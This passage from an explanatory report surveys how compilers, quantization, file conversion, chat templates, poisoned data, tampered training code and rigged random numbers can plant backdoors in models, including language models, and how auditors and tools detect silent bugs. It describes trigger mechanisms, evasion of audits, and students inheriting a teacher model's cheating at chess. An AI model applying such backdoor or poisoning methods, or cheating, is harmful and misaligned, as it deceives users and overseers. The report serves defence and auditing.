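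These triggers are much weaker than planted backdoors, in which a small pattern makes the model give almost any picture the label the attacker wants. Natural triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a standard 224-by-224 picture. The rest of the picture was random noise, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern would work on real photographs. It also doesn't show that an attacker could choose the resulting label. The original model was almost undecided between the two labels, so the compiled model's answer was hardly less justified than the original's.

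The result shows that decision equivalence fails for at least 31 widely used models with an official compiler. The true number may well be higher, because almost any classifier has inputs on which two labels nearly tie, and failing to find one for the other 69 models proves little. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a compiled model always gives the same labels as the original. But the result is not evidence of sabotage, or that users of these models often get wrong answers.

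### Language models and graphics chips

Chen and colleagues' text models were small by current standards. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to seven openly released language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. Their backdoor activates only when the text contains a trigger and the model is run with an optimization. Averaged over all the models and tasks, it succeeded 85 percent of the time with PyTorch's compiler, 62 percent with CUDA Graphs (an NVIDIA feature that replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations), and 95 percent with weights quantized to 8 bits.

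The backdoor is less well hidden than the one in the image classifiers. In the main comparison, which used PyTorch's compiler on two tasks, about one in ten triggered inputs did not produce the harmless answer even without optimization, so an auditor who happened to try the trigger would probably notice. The attack is also weaker when the victim uses different software. Models prepared for PyTorch's compiler gave the attacker's answer 55 percent of the time in vLLM, a popular serving program. In all four tasks, the model chose between two answers, such as whether or not a treatment was safe, so the results don't show how well the method would control longer open-ended text.

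The chip a model runs on can have the same effect as the compiler. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that one chosen picture got different labels on different NVIDIA GPUs. The picture contains no trigger. The attacker makes the model's top two scores for the picture nearly equal, then adjusts the weights slightly until the two chips produce different labels. This worked at least 94 percent of the time for nearly every pair of chips, and the models typically kept 99.8 percent of their original performance. But the attack affects only inputs that the attacker picked in advance, and it became ineffective with more than four of them.

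The attack failed completely for one model on one pair of devices because the two devices produced bit-for-bit identical results. Forcing every tool to round in the same order would therefore stop every attack that depends on rounding differences, though with some loss of speed.

The three teams tested several cheaper defences:

| Defence | Tested by | How often the backdoor still worked |
|---|---|---|
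| Further training on clean data | Chen and colleagues | 24%, 18% and 5% on three classifiers (chance: 10%, 10% and 1%) |
| One step of further training | Möller and colleagues | 6%, 0.3% and 0% on three classifiers |
| Further training of the later layers | Wang and colleagues | 0.6% on average, down from 85% |
| Adding noise to the input | Wang and colleagues | 47%, down from 85% |
| More precise arithmetic | Wang and colleagues | 77%, down from 85% |
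| Less precise (mixed) arithmetic | Möller and colleagues | About 25%, 20% and 10% on three classifiers |

Further training, or fine-tuning, is clearly the best of these. It needs trustworthy data and computing time, and because it changes the model, the owner has to repeat any earlier tests. It also seems less reliable in Chen and colleagues' experiment than in the other two. None of the teams designed their backdoors to survive fine-tuning, but a real attacker might. Fine-tuning also does not remove natural triggers, as one would expect if near-ties are normal in classifiers.

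More precise arithmetic hardly weakened the language-model backdoor, but it made the backdoor visible in the unoptimized model, where the share of triggered inputs that got a harmless answer fell from 89 to 23 percent. An auditor could therefore test the unoptimized model with more precise arithmetic, provided that some of the test inputs contain the trigger.

Chen and colleagues also considered proving mathematically that each compilation step preserves a model's meaning. They found that existing tools check for logical mistakes, but these backdoors need only normal rounding.

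### When quantization or conversion changes the model

Quantization rounds a model's weights much more coarsely than a compiler rounds its calculations, so it gives an attacker more room. A tool that rounds to the nearest tenth will turn both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. With billions of weights, an enormous number of different full-precision models become the same quantized model. If Q stands for the quantization tool, all the models that share a quantized version with M form the set

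E(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)}.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models in this set can behave differently. An attacker can therefore publish a harmless model whose quantized version is malicious. The quantization tool need not be compromised, and the victim unknowingly completes the attack by quantizing the model.

Dardini and colleagues demonstrated this with models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friendly and hostile forces in the tests. After quantization, they swapped the two in up to 85 percent of cases. The messages were synthetic and came from the same generator as the training examples, which probably made the attack easier than it would be with real ones. The results also varied between quantization methods, and the number of bits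 alone did not explain the differences.

Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple rounding methods. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended them to GGUF, a more complicated family of formats that many people use to run language models on their own computers. They tested three language models in nine versions of the format. The attacks made the models misbehave more often when quantized than at full precision, by 89 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85 for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30 for refusing harmless requests.

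The quantization tool can be malicious too. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which a compromised tool adds a backdoor as it quantizes the model, or chooses which way to round each weight. These attacks are closer to ImpNet, since the published weights may be clean.

Dardini and colleagues recommend testing the exact version that will go into service. This should work well against their own attack, because quantization alone activates it and the bad translations then appear in response to ordinary messages. It will do much less against a backdoor that also needs a rare trigger in the input. A developer who offers a model in several quantized versions has to test each one.

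Converting a model to another file format can also introduce a backdoor, because the file may contain more than weights. ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, stores the computation graph, and a tampered export tool can add a branch to it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment on this kind of structural backdoor. After the researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean data, the backdoor still worked 96 percent of the time, while a conventional one fell below 2 percent. Fine-tuning, the best defence against rounding attacks, is therefore ineffective against structural backdoors. Human review is not very reliable either, since only 37 percent of professional reviewers in a related study noticed an added branch.

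A commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in public models on Hugging Face, including one popular ONNX file. Childress and colleagues caution that these are not confirmed backdoors, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate them.

GGUF files also contain a chat template, a short piece of text with instructions for formatting a conversation before it reaches the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that someone who repackages a model can put a backdoor in the template without changing any weights. Unlike weights, a template is readable, and a user can easily compare it with the one the model's developer published. But people often modify templates for legitimate reasons, and an automatic comparison would flag those changes too, so somebody would still have to read each one and work out what it does.

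## Can data pipelines and training code plant a backdoor?

A compiler acts on a model that has already been trained. Tools used earlier have more influence because they determine what the model learns. Researchers have planted backdoors through the training data, the code that measures the model's errors, the order of the examples, the model's architecture and the random numbers used in training. For large language models, the evidence is strongest for backdoors planted through data. A mathematical proof shows that nobody can detect a backdoor planted through the random numbers, but it covers only restricted kinds of network.

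### A few hundred documents

Download scripts and filters determine which documents a model learns from. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, so an attacker can try to plant harmful examples by publishing them, which is called data poisoning. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that data poisoning was practical and estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), that would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training collection.

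Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a certain percentage of the training data. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, that share was 0.1 percent. If attackers always needed that share, large models would be fairly safe, because 0.1 percent of their training text is an enormous amount.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. This was true even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

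For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 percent. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the tokens, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. So the attack doesn't get harder as models grow, and it may get easier, since a larger training set gives an attacker more places to put the same few documents.

In two smaller sets of experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. In one, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The pattern held there even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

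The researchers tested simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and a more complicated one, such as sabotaging a particular kind of computer code, might take more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiments don't show how many would have got past a developer's filters.

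An auditor would have to inspect the exact collection that reached the model, since a list of sources doesn't show what the pages contained on the day of the download. Spot checks are very unlikely to find poisoned documents. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's data would have held about 155 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have had a 1.6 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A program could easily search for gibberish, but the auditor would need to know what to have it look for. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to give a chosen response to a chosen prompt, although the response never appeared in its training data.

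### Data written by another model

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. The usual worry is that this text contains visible mistakes, like the stray instructions in the Apertus image captions. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model, the teacher, can pass a trait to another, the student, through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

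In the standard experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they train the student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

A backdoor can pass from a teacher model to a student through number sequences, just as a fondness for owls can. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained students on about 90,000 number sequences from each teacher. The students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names, with a range of 15 to 38.8 percent across the three students, and on none of the other prompts.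 The backdoor was much weaker than in the teachers, which answered in French on 95.5 percent of prompts with female names.

Two features of this experiment made the transfer easier. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers. The researchers also kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher, which an honest data supplier would have no reason to do. When they used only the numbers, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate reached 17 percent before falling to 8.5 percent. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and make no claim about commercial training. But another of their experiments involved a trait closer to a real safety problem. Students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared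 with 10.9 percent for the original model.

Subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and student come from different base models. Cloud and colleagues first reported this, and Dubiński and colleagues confirmed it with a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent accuracy after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with another company's base model scored 9.5 percent, about the same as without the training, although it could learn the task well from direct examples.

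Using a different base model is good protection but not a guarantee. In "phantom transfer", a variant that uses written answers instead of numbers, a preference passed between different base models, though later investigators found that the text still contained faint hints of the preference, which human readers and other models could often identify. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer between base models in the original number experiment.

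Researchers have also disagreed about how fragile the effect is. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts nearly 17 million numbers, while LoRA at "rank 8" adjusts 65,536. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student chose the wolf 50.4 percent of the time when the test began with the same standard introduction as its training examples, but 12.9 percent of the time without it.

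The finding about rank has not held up well. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3 percent. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, so their figures show how much transfer is possible, not how much a typical developer should expect. Still, the result complicates auditing, because the same data can be almost harmless in one training run but not in another.

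A partial explanation is that the teacher's instruction shifts its internal calculations in one consistent direction, known as a steering vector. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student trained on the teacher's output learns the same shift. This would fit the finding that transfer fails between different base models, whose internal directions may not match. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that transfer becomes far more reliable when researchers apply such a vector directly to the teacher instead of giving it an instruction. But a single steering vector can't explain all transfer. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred part of a skill, predicting the output of a small random network, and the best single vector they could find reproduced it only on familiar kinds of input.

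Reading the data is a poor check here. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preferences for animals from its faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference as when it was unrelated. The paper suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model. Both seem sensible, and the record should also include the base model. But if the teacher has a backdoor with a rare trigger, testing the teacher is no easier than testing the student.

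### Tampered training code

Clean data can still produce a backdoored model if the training code is dishonest. The most direct target is the loss function, which calculates the error that training tries to reduce. Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov demonstrated this attack in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021). In simplified form, their code replaced the ordinary loss with

ordinary loss + λ × hidden loss,

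where the hidden loss is small only if the model obeys the trigger, and λ sets how much that counts. The code made its own triggered examples in the computer's memory while the model was training. It therefore left no trace in the stored dataset, and the attacker never needed to see the data or the finished model.

To rule out a hidden second goal in the training loss, an auditor has to read the loss code that actually ran, including any library it called. The auditor can also recompute a few weight updates with independently written code and compare them with the originals. A hidden goal should cause differences much larger than rounding error, but this check could miss tampered code that activates only occasionally.

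The next target is the program that chooses the order of the examples. A model doesn't learn from all its data at once. At each step, the training code takes a small batch B of examples and adjusts the weights w:

new w = w − η × g(w, B).

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, which points in the direction that would increase the error on that batch. The final weights depend on which examples are in each batch and on the order of the batches. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only the order of the training data can exploit this. The attacker looks for batches of ordinary examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. Training on them changes the weights roughly as poisoned data would, although every example is genuine. The attacker could also order the data to slow the model's learning or undo it.

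Their models were small by current standards, and finding suitable batches takes work, so this attack looks less practical than poisoning. Order also seems to matter much less when the data itself is poisoned. Souly and colleagues varied how often poisoned batches appeared and how many poisoned examples each contained, but the attack's success still depended mostly on the total number of poisoned examples. Putting many of them in one batch made them somewhat less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

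To detect tampering with the order of training examples, an auditor needs a log of which examples went into each batch and a way to check that the shuffling procedure the developer described produced that order. Most such procedures use a random number generator, so the auditor has to check the generator too.

The third target in the code is the architecture, where an attacker can add a hidden branch like ImpNet's. Childress and colleagues trace the idea to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, whose branch reacted to a checkerboard pattern in an image. Many developers now let a program search for a good architecture, which gives attackers two more options. They can tamper with the search so that it proposes an architecture with a built-in weakness, or they can hide an extra path in the resulting design, which is often complicated enough to conceal one.

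The possible damage has also grown. When serving software processes several users' requests together, the calculations for one user should never affect another's. Küchler and colleagues designed architectures that break this separation, so that an attacker can use their own request to read, replace or subtly influence another user's answer.

The branch has to be somewhere in the model's computation graph, so the auditor knows where to look. Childress and colleagues consider a trigger easiest to find and remove when it is confined to one layer. Triggers spread over several layers and mixed with legitimate calculations are hard to find because no single piece looks malicious.

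### A backdoor in the random numbers

Even if an auditor has checked the data, code and architecture and all are clean, the trainer may still control the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and shuffle its data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for certain learning methods, controlling these numbers is enough to plant a backdoor.

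The proof defines "undetectable" through a test in which an auditor receives a model and has to guess whether it is clean or backdoored. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can guess noticeably better than a coin toss by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the program also has the architecture, every weight and the training data. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

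Any model can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor with black-box access, who can run the model but not read it. The attacker adds a checker for digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker then hides a valid signature in the fine details of an input, which makes the checker override the model's output. The method assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography does. An auditor who reads the model still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, but might well notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide.

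The white-box result is more surprising. It concerns a method called random Fourier features, which produces a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign[w₁ cos 2π(g₁·x + b₁) + … + wₘ cos 2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)].

The input x is a list of numbers, and g·x means multiplying g and x item by item and adding up the results. The lists g₁ to gₘ and the numbers b₁ to bₘ are random and stay fixed during training, which adjusts only the weights w₁ to wₘ.

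An honest trainer draws each g from the ordinary bell curve. A dishonest one first chooses a secret list k, the key, and then draws every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. This adds about one half to every g·x (whole numbers make no difference to a cosine), and

cos 2π(t + ½) = −cos 2πt.

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Nothing in the model looks like a trigger detector. The trainer can follow the agreed method on the agreed data, and can even show the auditor the random numbers afterwards.

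The auditor can't find the key because it is a secret direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, with far too many directions to try. Plotted in a plane containing that direction, the random lists would fall into stripes, whereas lists made without a backdoor would form a round cloud. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way of telling the two apart would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and have based new encryption standards on them. If they are wrong, the proof no longer guarantees that the auditor can't efficiently tell the lists apart.

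The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. A second version covers a similar network with a more common activation function, under a different assumption about which problems are computationally hard. In most modern networks, training changes all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoor could survive that. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof relies on knowing how clean weights are distributed. Nobody has a formula for that distribution in an already trained model with many layers.

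The key may also be less useful than it first appeared. Classifiers have natural weaknesses called adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that they get wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs much smaller alterations. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the key is applied can recover it by subtracting one from the other.

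### From a theorem to working software

A proof doesn't show that an attack is easy to build, so in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) wrote the white-box version using only NumPy and SciPy, two standard numerical libraries. Their implementation shows that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models in weights or behaviour. The guarantee still comes from the theorem, because a handful of tests can't rule out that another test would detect the backdoor.

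Extending the theorem to more realistic models has been harder. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider range of models, but only obfuscated ones, which have been deliberately scrambled so that nobody can understand how they work. The scrambling is far too slow for practical use. A developer who published such a model would also give up the openness that makes an audit worthwhile.

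Bogdanov and colleagues show how to backdoor deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image. As in the 2022 attack, the attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated.

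Their guarantee is stronger in one respect, because even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing, and that advantage shrinks roughly in line with the square root of m/n. However, their backdoor has a different effect, letting the attacker alter any input substantially while barely changing the network's output. This could make a system treat two different things as a match, but it doesn't let the attacker choose any output they want. Their demonstration used small pictures of clothing, and few large models keep their first layer random and fixed, so the direct threat to current language models looks small.

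### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. A user who needs x + y picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and finally for the sum of those two answers. The u cancels out, and the user avoids asking directly for x + y, which might be one of the bad inputs. All three answers will be right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most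 common result without ever learning which inputs were bad.

The attacker chooses which inputs a backdoored model gets wrong, and the defender avoids relying on the model's answer to a suspicious input. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so they change at a constant rate along any line through the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, runs the model on them, and uses the two answers to calculate what the answer to the suspicious input should be. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few corrupted answers. The attacker can't corrupt many, because the model would then do badly in an ordinary accuracy test.

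The defender can use this method without knowing how the attacker built the backdoor or having access to the weights, but the correct answers must follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the method works for answers close to linear rules, polynomials, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs, let alone good replies to questions, have such a pattern. The model must also be very accurate. For an input with 1,000 numbers, the basic linear method needs a model whose usual errors are 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept at the end. An improved version needs less accuracy, provided the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

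Two better-known methods apply to a wider range of models but offer weaker protection. The first is to average the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this blocks backdoors that depend on small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. The second is further training, which worked fairly well against the backdoors that rely on a compiler's rounding. But the same paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any network so that standard training leaves every weight unchanged. The owner would surely notice if hours of training changed nothing, but a subtler attacker might protect only the backdoor from training.

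### What an auditor can learn from the finished model

For some of these attacks, the finished model is the best place to look. An auditor who examines the complete computation graph can search for an extra branch without knowing whether a programmer, an architecture search or an export tool added it. Testing also works if the trigger is common, as female names are. A reasonably varied set of prompts would soon expose the backdoor that made student models answer in French, even if the auditor didn't know it had arrived through number sequences.

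Inspection is much less useful when the backdoor is in the weights and its trigger is rare. Poisoned documents, a tampered loss function and a maliciously chosen batch order can all produce a backdoored model with an ordinary architecture and good test scores. Detectors may catch some of these backdoors, since most haven't been proven undetectable, but a clean result can't replace records of the data, the code and the batch order. For models covered by the white-box theorems, examining the weights can't show whether there is a backdoor.

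The alternative is to verify the training itself. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove that a calculation followed an agreed procedure, but the theorem on random numbers shows that this isn't enough if the trainer picks the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three solutions. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that they were drawn properly, or several parties can generate them together, in which case only one party needs to be honest. Agreed random numbers also let an outsider rerun the training.

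Proving that a model was trained correctly takes considerably more computing than training it. The proof works only when the customer specifies the data and the method and hires the trainer just for computing power. Someone who downloads a finished model has specified neither, so even a perfect proof would show only that the developer followed their own plan.

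## How do ordinary bugs change a model without anyone noticing?

A toolchain can also change a model by accident, through silent bugs in a compiler, a training library or a serving program. Skilled engineers have needed weeks or months to find such bugs, even when they knew something was wrong.

### A compiler bug behind a workaround

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the model to users. The bug with the most complicated history was in a compiler.

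A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. To avoid nonsense, the serving software keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then picks one of them at random according to their probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software should always pick the most likely token.

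In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely token sometimes went missing at temperature zero on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but part of the chip works natively in 32 bits, so XLA, the chips' compiler, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Operations that should have identified the same most likely token then ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones.

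Mixing 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic can make a model drop its most likely token, as a made-up example shows. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so between 0.25 and 0.5 it can hold only multiples of 1/512. A probability of 0.4010 becomes 205/512, or about 0.4004. Suppose this is the highest probability, and one operation finds it in 32 bits while another keeps only the tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The second operation discards the most likely token, because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

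The engineers added a workaround for the temperature-zero case. In August 2025 they identified the mismatch in precision as the root cause, rewrote the sampling code to fix it, and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most likely tokens quickly by allowing errors among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

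Strictly speaking, only the second problem was a compiler bug. The extra precision was expected behaviour, which XLA enables by default. The two problems produced much the same symptom, so it was easy to think that one fix would deal with both.

The compiler bug was also inconsistent. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models, though the engineers never reproduced it on one of those. They switched to an exact version of top-k, which now needed much less computing power than it once had, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. These changes made the system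 slightly less efficient.

The other two bugs lay outside the compiler. In one, the software that distributes requests sent some of them to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, but a routine load-balancing change raised the figure to 16 percent in the worst hour. In the other, a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

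### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried them on a small share of traffic first, but none of this caught the bugs. According to the postmortem, this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token does not always spoil the final answer. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look like random variation, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

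The postmortem also cites overly noisy evaluations as part of the problem. For a rough calculation, suppose the routing bug early on spoiled every one of the 0.8 percent of requests it touched, and the model normally answered 70 percent of test questions correctly. Its score would have fallen by just over half a point. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.4 points. Engineers comparing scores from before and after the change would have needed more than 50,000 questions in each test to be reasonably sure of seeing the drop. Even then, the test would have had to go through the same routing system as users' requests.

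Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. It also asked users to keep reporting problems. User reports are useful because users noticed these problems before the evaluations detected them.

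### When the training loss looks normal

Serving bugs leave the weights unchanged, so fixing the software restores the old model. A training bug affects the weights themselves, so its effects remain after the code is fixed. Engineers mainly watch the loss during training, but Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Plumbline* that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the tokens it receives. Those tokens may still be the wrong ones, or the software may save, reload or export the weights incorrectly.

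Even a bug in the central calculation may barely change the loss. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that appeared when the training software split a model across several GPUs. Each GPU held part of the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, and the software looked up the wrong entries. The model still trained, and its loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3 percent from that of a correct run. The researchers' tool, also called TTrace, found the bug in 54 seconds by examining a single step.

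TTrace compares the suspect program, which runs on many GPUs, with a simple version of the same training that runs on one. The simple version is the trusted reference, because it has none of the code for splitting up the work, where many of these bugs occur. Both versions start with the same weights and the same data. TTrace records the numbers that go into and come out of each part of the model, reassembles the pieces from the different GPUs, and calculates the relative difference

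‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is a table of numbers from the reference, B is the matching table from the suspect program, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares.

TTrace estimates how much of this difference rounding can explain by running the reference again with the inputs changed by about one rounding error and measuring how far the change spreads through the model. In tests on models of up to 128 layers, correct programs differed from the reference by about as much as this second run did. The bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted caused errors roughly a hundred times the size of a rounding error. TTrace then locates a bug by giving each part of the model the same input in both versions, so that an error in one part can't spread to the next.

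This takes much of the guesswork out of setting a margin for rounding, at least for accidents, if not for deliberate attacks.

Jiang and colleagues collected 11 known silent bugs in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, the training library that the Apertus team adapted, and its companion TransformerEngine. TTrace detected all 11. One bug stopped the software from updating the weights, and another divided the model wrongly among the GPUs, so that the wrong model got trained. The researchers then tried many combinations of parallel modes in the latest releases and found three new silent bugs, each of which made some of the gradients wrong. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time the paper came out.

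The method needs a reference that fits on one device, so engineers must test a smaller version of a very large model. A passing result covers only the model and settings tested. The comparison also misses faults in code that the reference and the tested implementation share.

TrainCheck, a tool from another research team, checks a training program without needing a second version of it. Gwardys (2026) explains in *torchtest2* that TrainCheck monitors training runs known to be good and infers rules that they all follow, about the order of function calls or how variables change. For example, a rule might be that the program always clears the old gradients before calculating new ones. TrainCheck then monitors a new run and raises an alarm if the run breaks a rule. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one training step. However, somebody has to supply the good runs, and if they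 all contain the same mistake, TrainCheck could learn it as a rule.

### Most of the bugs are outside the model

Gwardys's own tool, torchtest2, is much simpler to use. It runs 18 checks on a model and one batch of data before training starts, usually in about a second. For example, it checks that every weight receives a gradient and that changing one example in a batch doesn't change the results for the others. When Gwardys planted bugs in 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool, it caught 78 percent of the bugs.

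The tool is much less useful against the silent errors that people have run into in practice. Of the 18 in TrainCheck's public collection, Gwardys judged that 15 could not be caught by any tool that examines only the model before training. They included compiler bugs, data lost in transfers between GPUs, mistakes in distributed training and a training loop that never cleared its gradients. Gwardys was able to recreate two of the other three, and the tool flagged both. These results are compatible with those for the planted bugs, which were of kinds that a model tester could plausibly detect. But 18 errors is a small sample, so the share of all silent errors that such tools miss could be quite different.

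For an auditor this is a practical argument against concentrating on the model's code. Plumbline, which Amazon uses in production, covers far more of the surrounding software. It takes advantage of the fact that many steps in a training pipeline only copy or rearrange information. Rounding can't explain a mismatch in such a step, so the check can demand an exact match:

- **Loading:** the tool fills every weight with a "not a number" marker before loading the model, so any weight that the loading code skips will stand out.
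- **Exporting:** it trains the model for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and compares the exported weights with the originals bit for bit.
- **Saving and resuming:** it compares the full state of the run before and after an interruption, on every machine.
- **Data:** it runs each training conversation through the model developer's official formatting and checks that the tokens are the same.

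Only the arithmetic needs a margin, so a good part of the pipeline can still be compared bit for bit. To check the arithmetic, Plumbline compares the gradients from one step with a 32-bit calculation on an ordinary processor and allows a difference of up to four times the noise it has measured.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline tested 13 combinations of training framework and newly released model. It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. A mistake with the same cause in two frameworks counts as two problems. People had already fixed or reported 42 of the 61, including eight that the Amazon team raised first.

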